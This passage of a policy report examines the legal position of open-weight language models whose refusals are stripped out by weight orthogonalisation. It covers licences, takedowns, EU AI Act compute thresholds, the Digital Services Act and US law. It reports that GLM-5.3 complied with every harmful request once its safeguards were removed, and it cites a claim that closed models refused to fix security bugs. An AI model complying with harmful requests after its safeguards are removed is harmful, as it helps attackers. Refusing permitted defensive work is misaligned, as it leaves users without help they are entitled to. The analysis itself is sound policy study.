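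Licence conditions can vary even between one developer's models. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence specific to that model instead of a standard one, so whether someone may publish an edited version depends on that licence's terms.

A developer whose licence has been breached can send a hub a copyright notice asking it to take the model down. Hugging Face's policy describes the usual American procedure, in which the uploader may send a counter-notification. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, the developer has 14 business days to take legal action. If the developer doesn't, the hub can restore the model.

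Developers may not be able to rely on copyright takedown requests to control modified models, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers set by software during training rather than written by a person. A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but that is harder against somebody who got the weights from a redistributor and never accepted the developer's terms. The developer would also have to find the person, who may be anonymous or live in another country.

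Licences have most influence on people who mean to respect them, as Young did by withholding the edited Gemma models.

Developers have more control over a model before they release its weights. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It planned to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls in that time.

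The model's refusals could still be removed after the delay. Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September, in which GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. In a separate test, it developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Two weeks may be enough to find and correct some problems, but extra time can't guarantee permanent refusal because no developer has a proven way to achieve it.

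### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. Providers must, for example, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and mitigate the risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

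Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this applies to changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Weight orthogonalisation falls far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

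6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a model of this size at under $5, which buys perhaps 10¹⁹ operations at most. The edit would therefore use less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the amount in the test.

Computation is a reasonable measure of how much somebody has added to a model's abilities, but a poor measure of how much they have weakened its safeguards. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that removing refusal from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. Under the current guidelines, though, most people who modify models this way are unlikely to count as providers.

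Hosting services come under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065). A host isn't liable for illegal content that users upload if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. The host must give people a way to report illegal content and explain any removal to the uploader, but it has no general duty to monitor what it stores.

These rules apply to modified models only where some other law makes the content illegal. The AI Act doesn't make it illegal for a language model to lack refusals, so a notice complaining only of that would probably not oblige a hub to act. The hub could still remove the model under its own terms. The rules require a hub to explain a removal to the uploader, not to journalists, so Hugging Face may have given the uploader a reason for the October removal despite its public silence.

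The EU has gone further on sexual images. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems designed to create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. When they wrote, the Council had not yet formally adopted the package containing the ban. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July.

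This ban can therefore apply to a system that lacks safeguards, even if nobody designed it for abuse. Neither Hugging Face's clause on unauthorised access nor the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models has an equivalent provision. But the ban covers a narrow category of harm, and it applies to AI systems on the EU market. It may be harder to apply to a file of weights, which somebody else has to build into a working program.

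### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law against removing refusal from an open-weight model or publishing the modified model. Criminal law applies to what people do with it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes unauthorised access to computers, whatever software the attacker used.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects websites from liability for what their users post, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and copyright. A hub could argue that an uploaded model is user content. It is less certain that the protection extends to text or images that a hosted model generates, since the user who uploaded the model didn't create them. This matters more for a service that runs modified models than for a hub that only stores them.

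Some US states regulate developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Editing a finished model is not training in that sense, and it takes negligible computation. The main duties fall on the original developer, as in the EU.

WXXI News reported in May 2026 that some members of Congress were taking notice of modified models, and a demonstration took place in the House in late April. Neither that demonstration nor Hassan's letter to Hugging Face creates a legal duty.

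The White House has been wary of restricting open-weight models. In July 2026 its adviser on AI, David Sacks, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". He also objected to limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. He cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The claim came from a single developer, not a benchmark (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

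Sacks' example of refusals hindering defensive work supports training models to refuse less often in such cases. It is a weaker argument for leaving the distribution of modified models unregulated, because a model that never refuses will help attackers and defenders alike.
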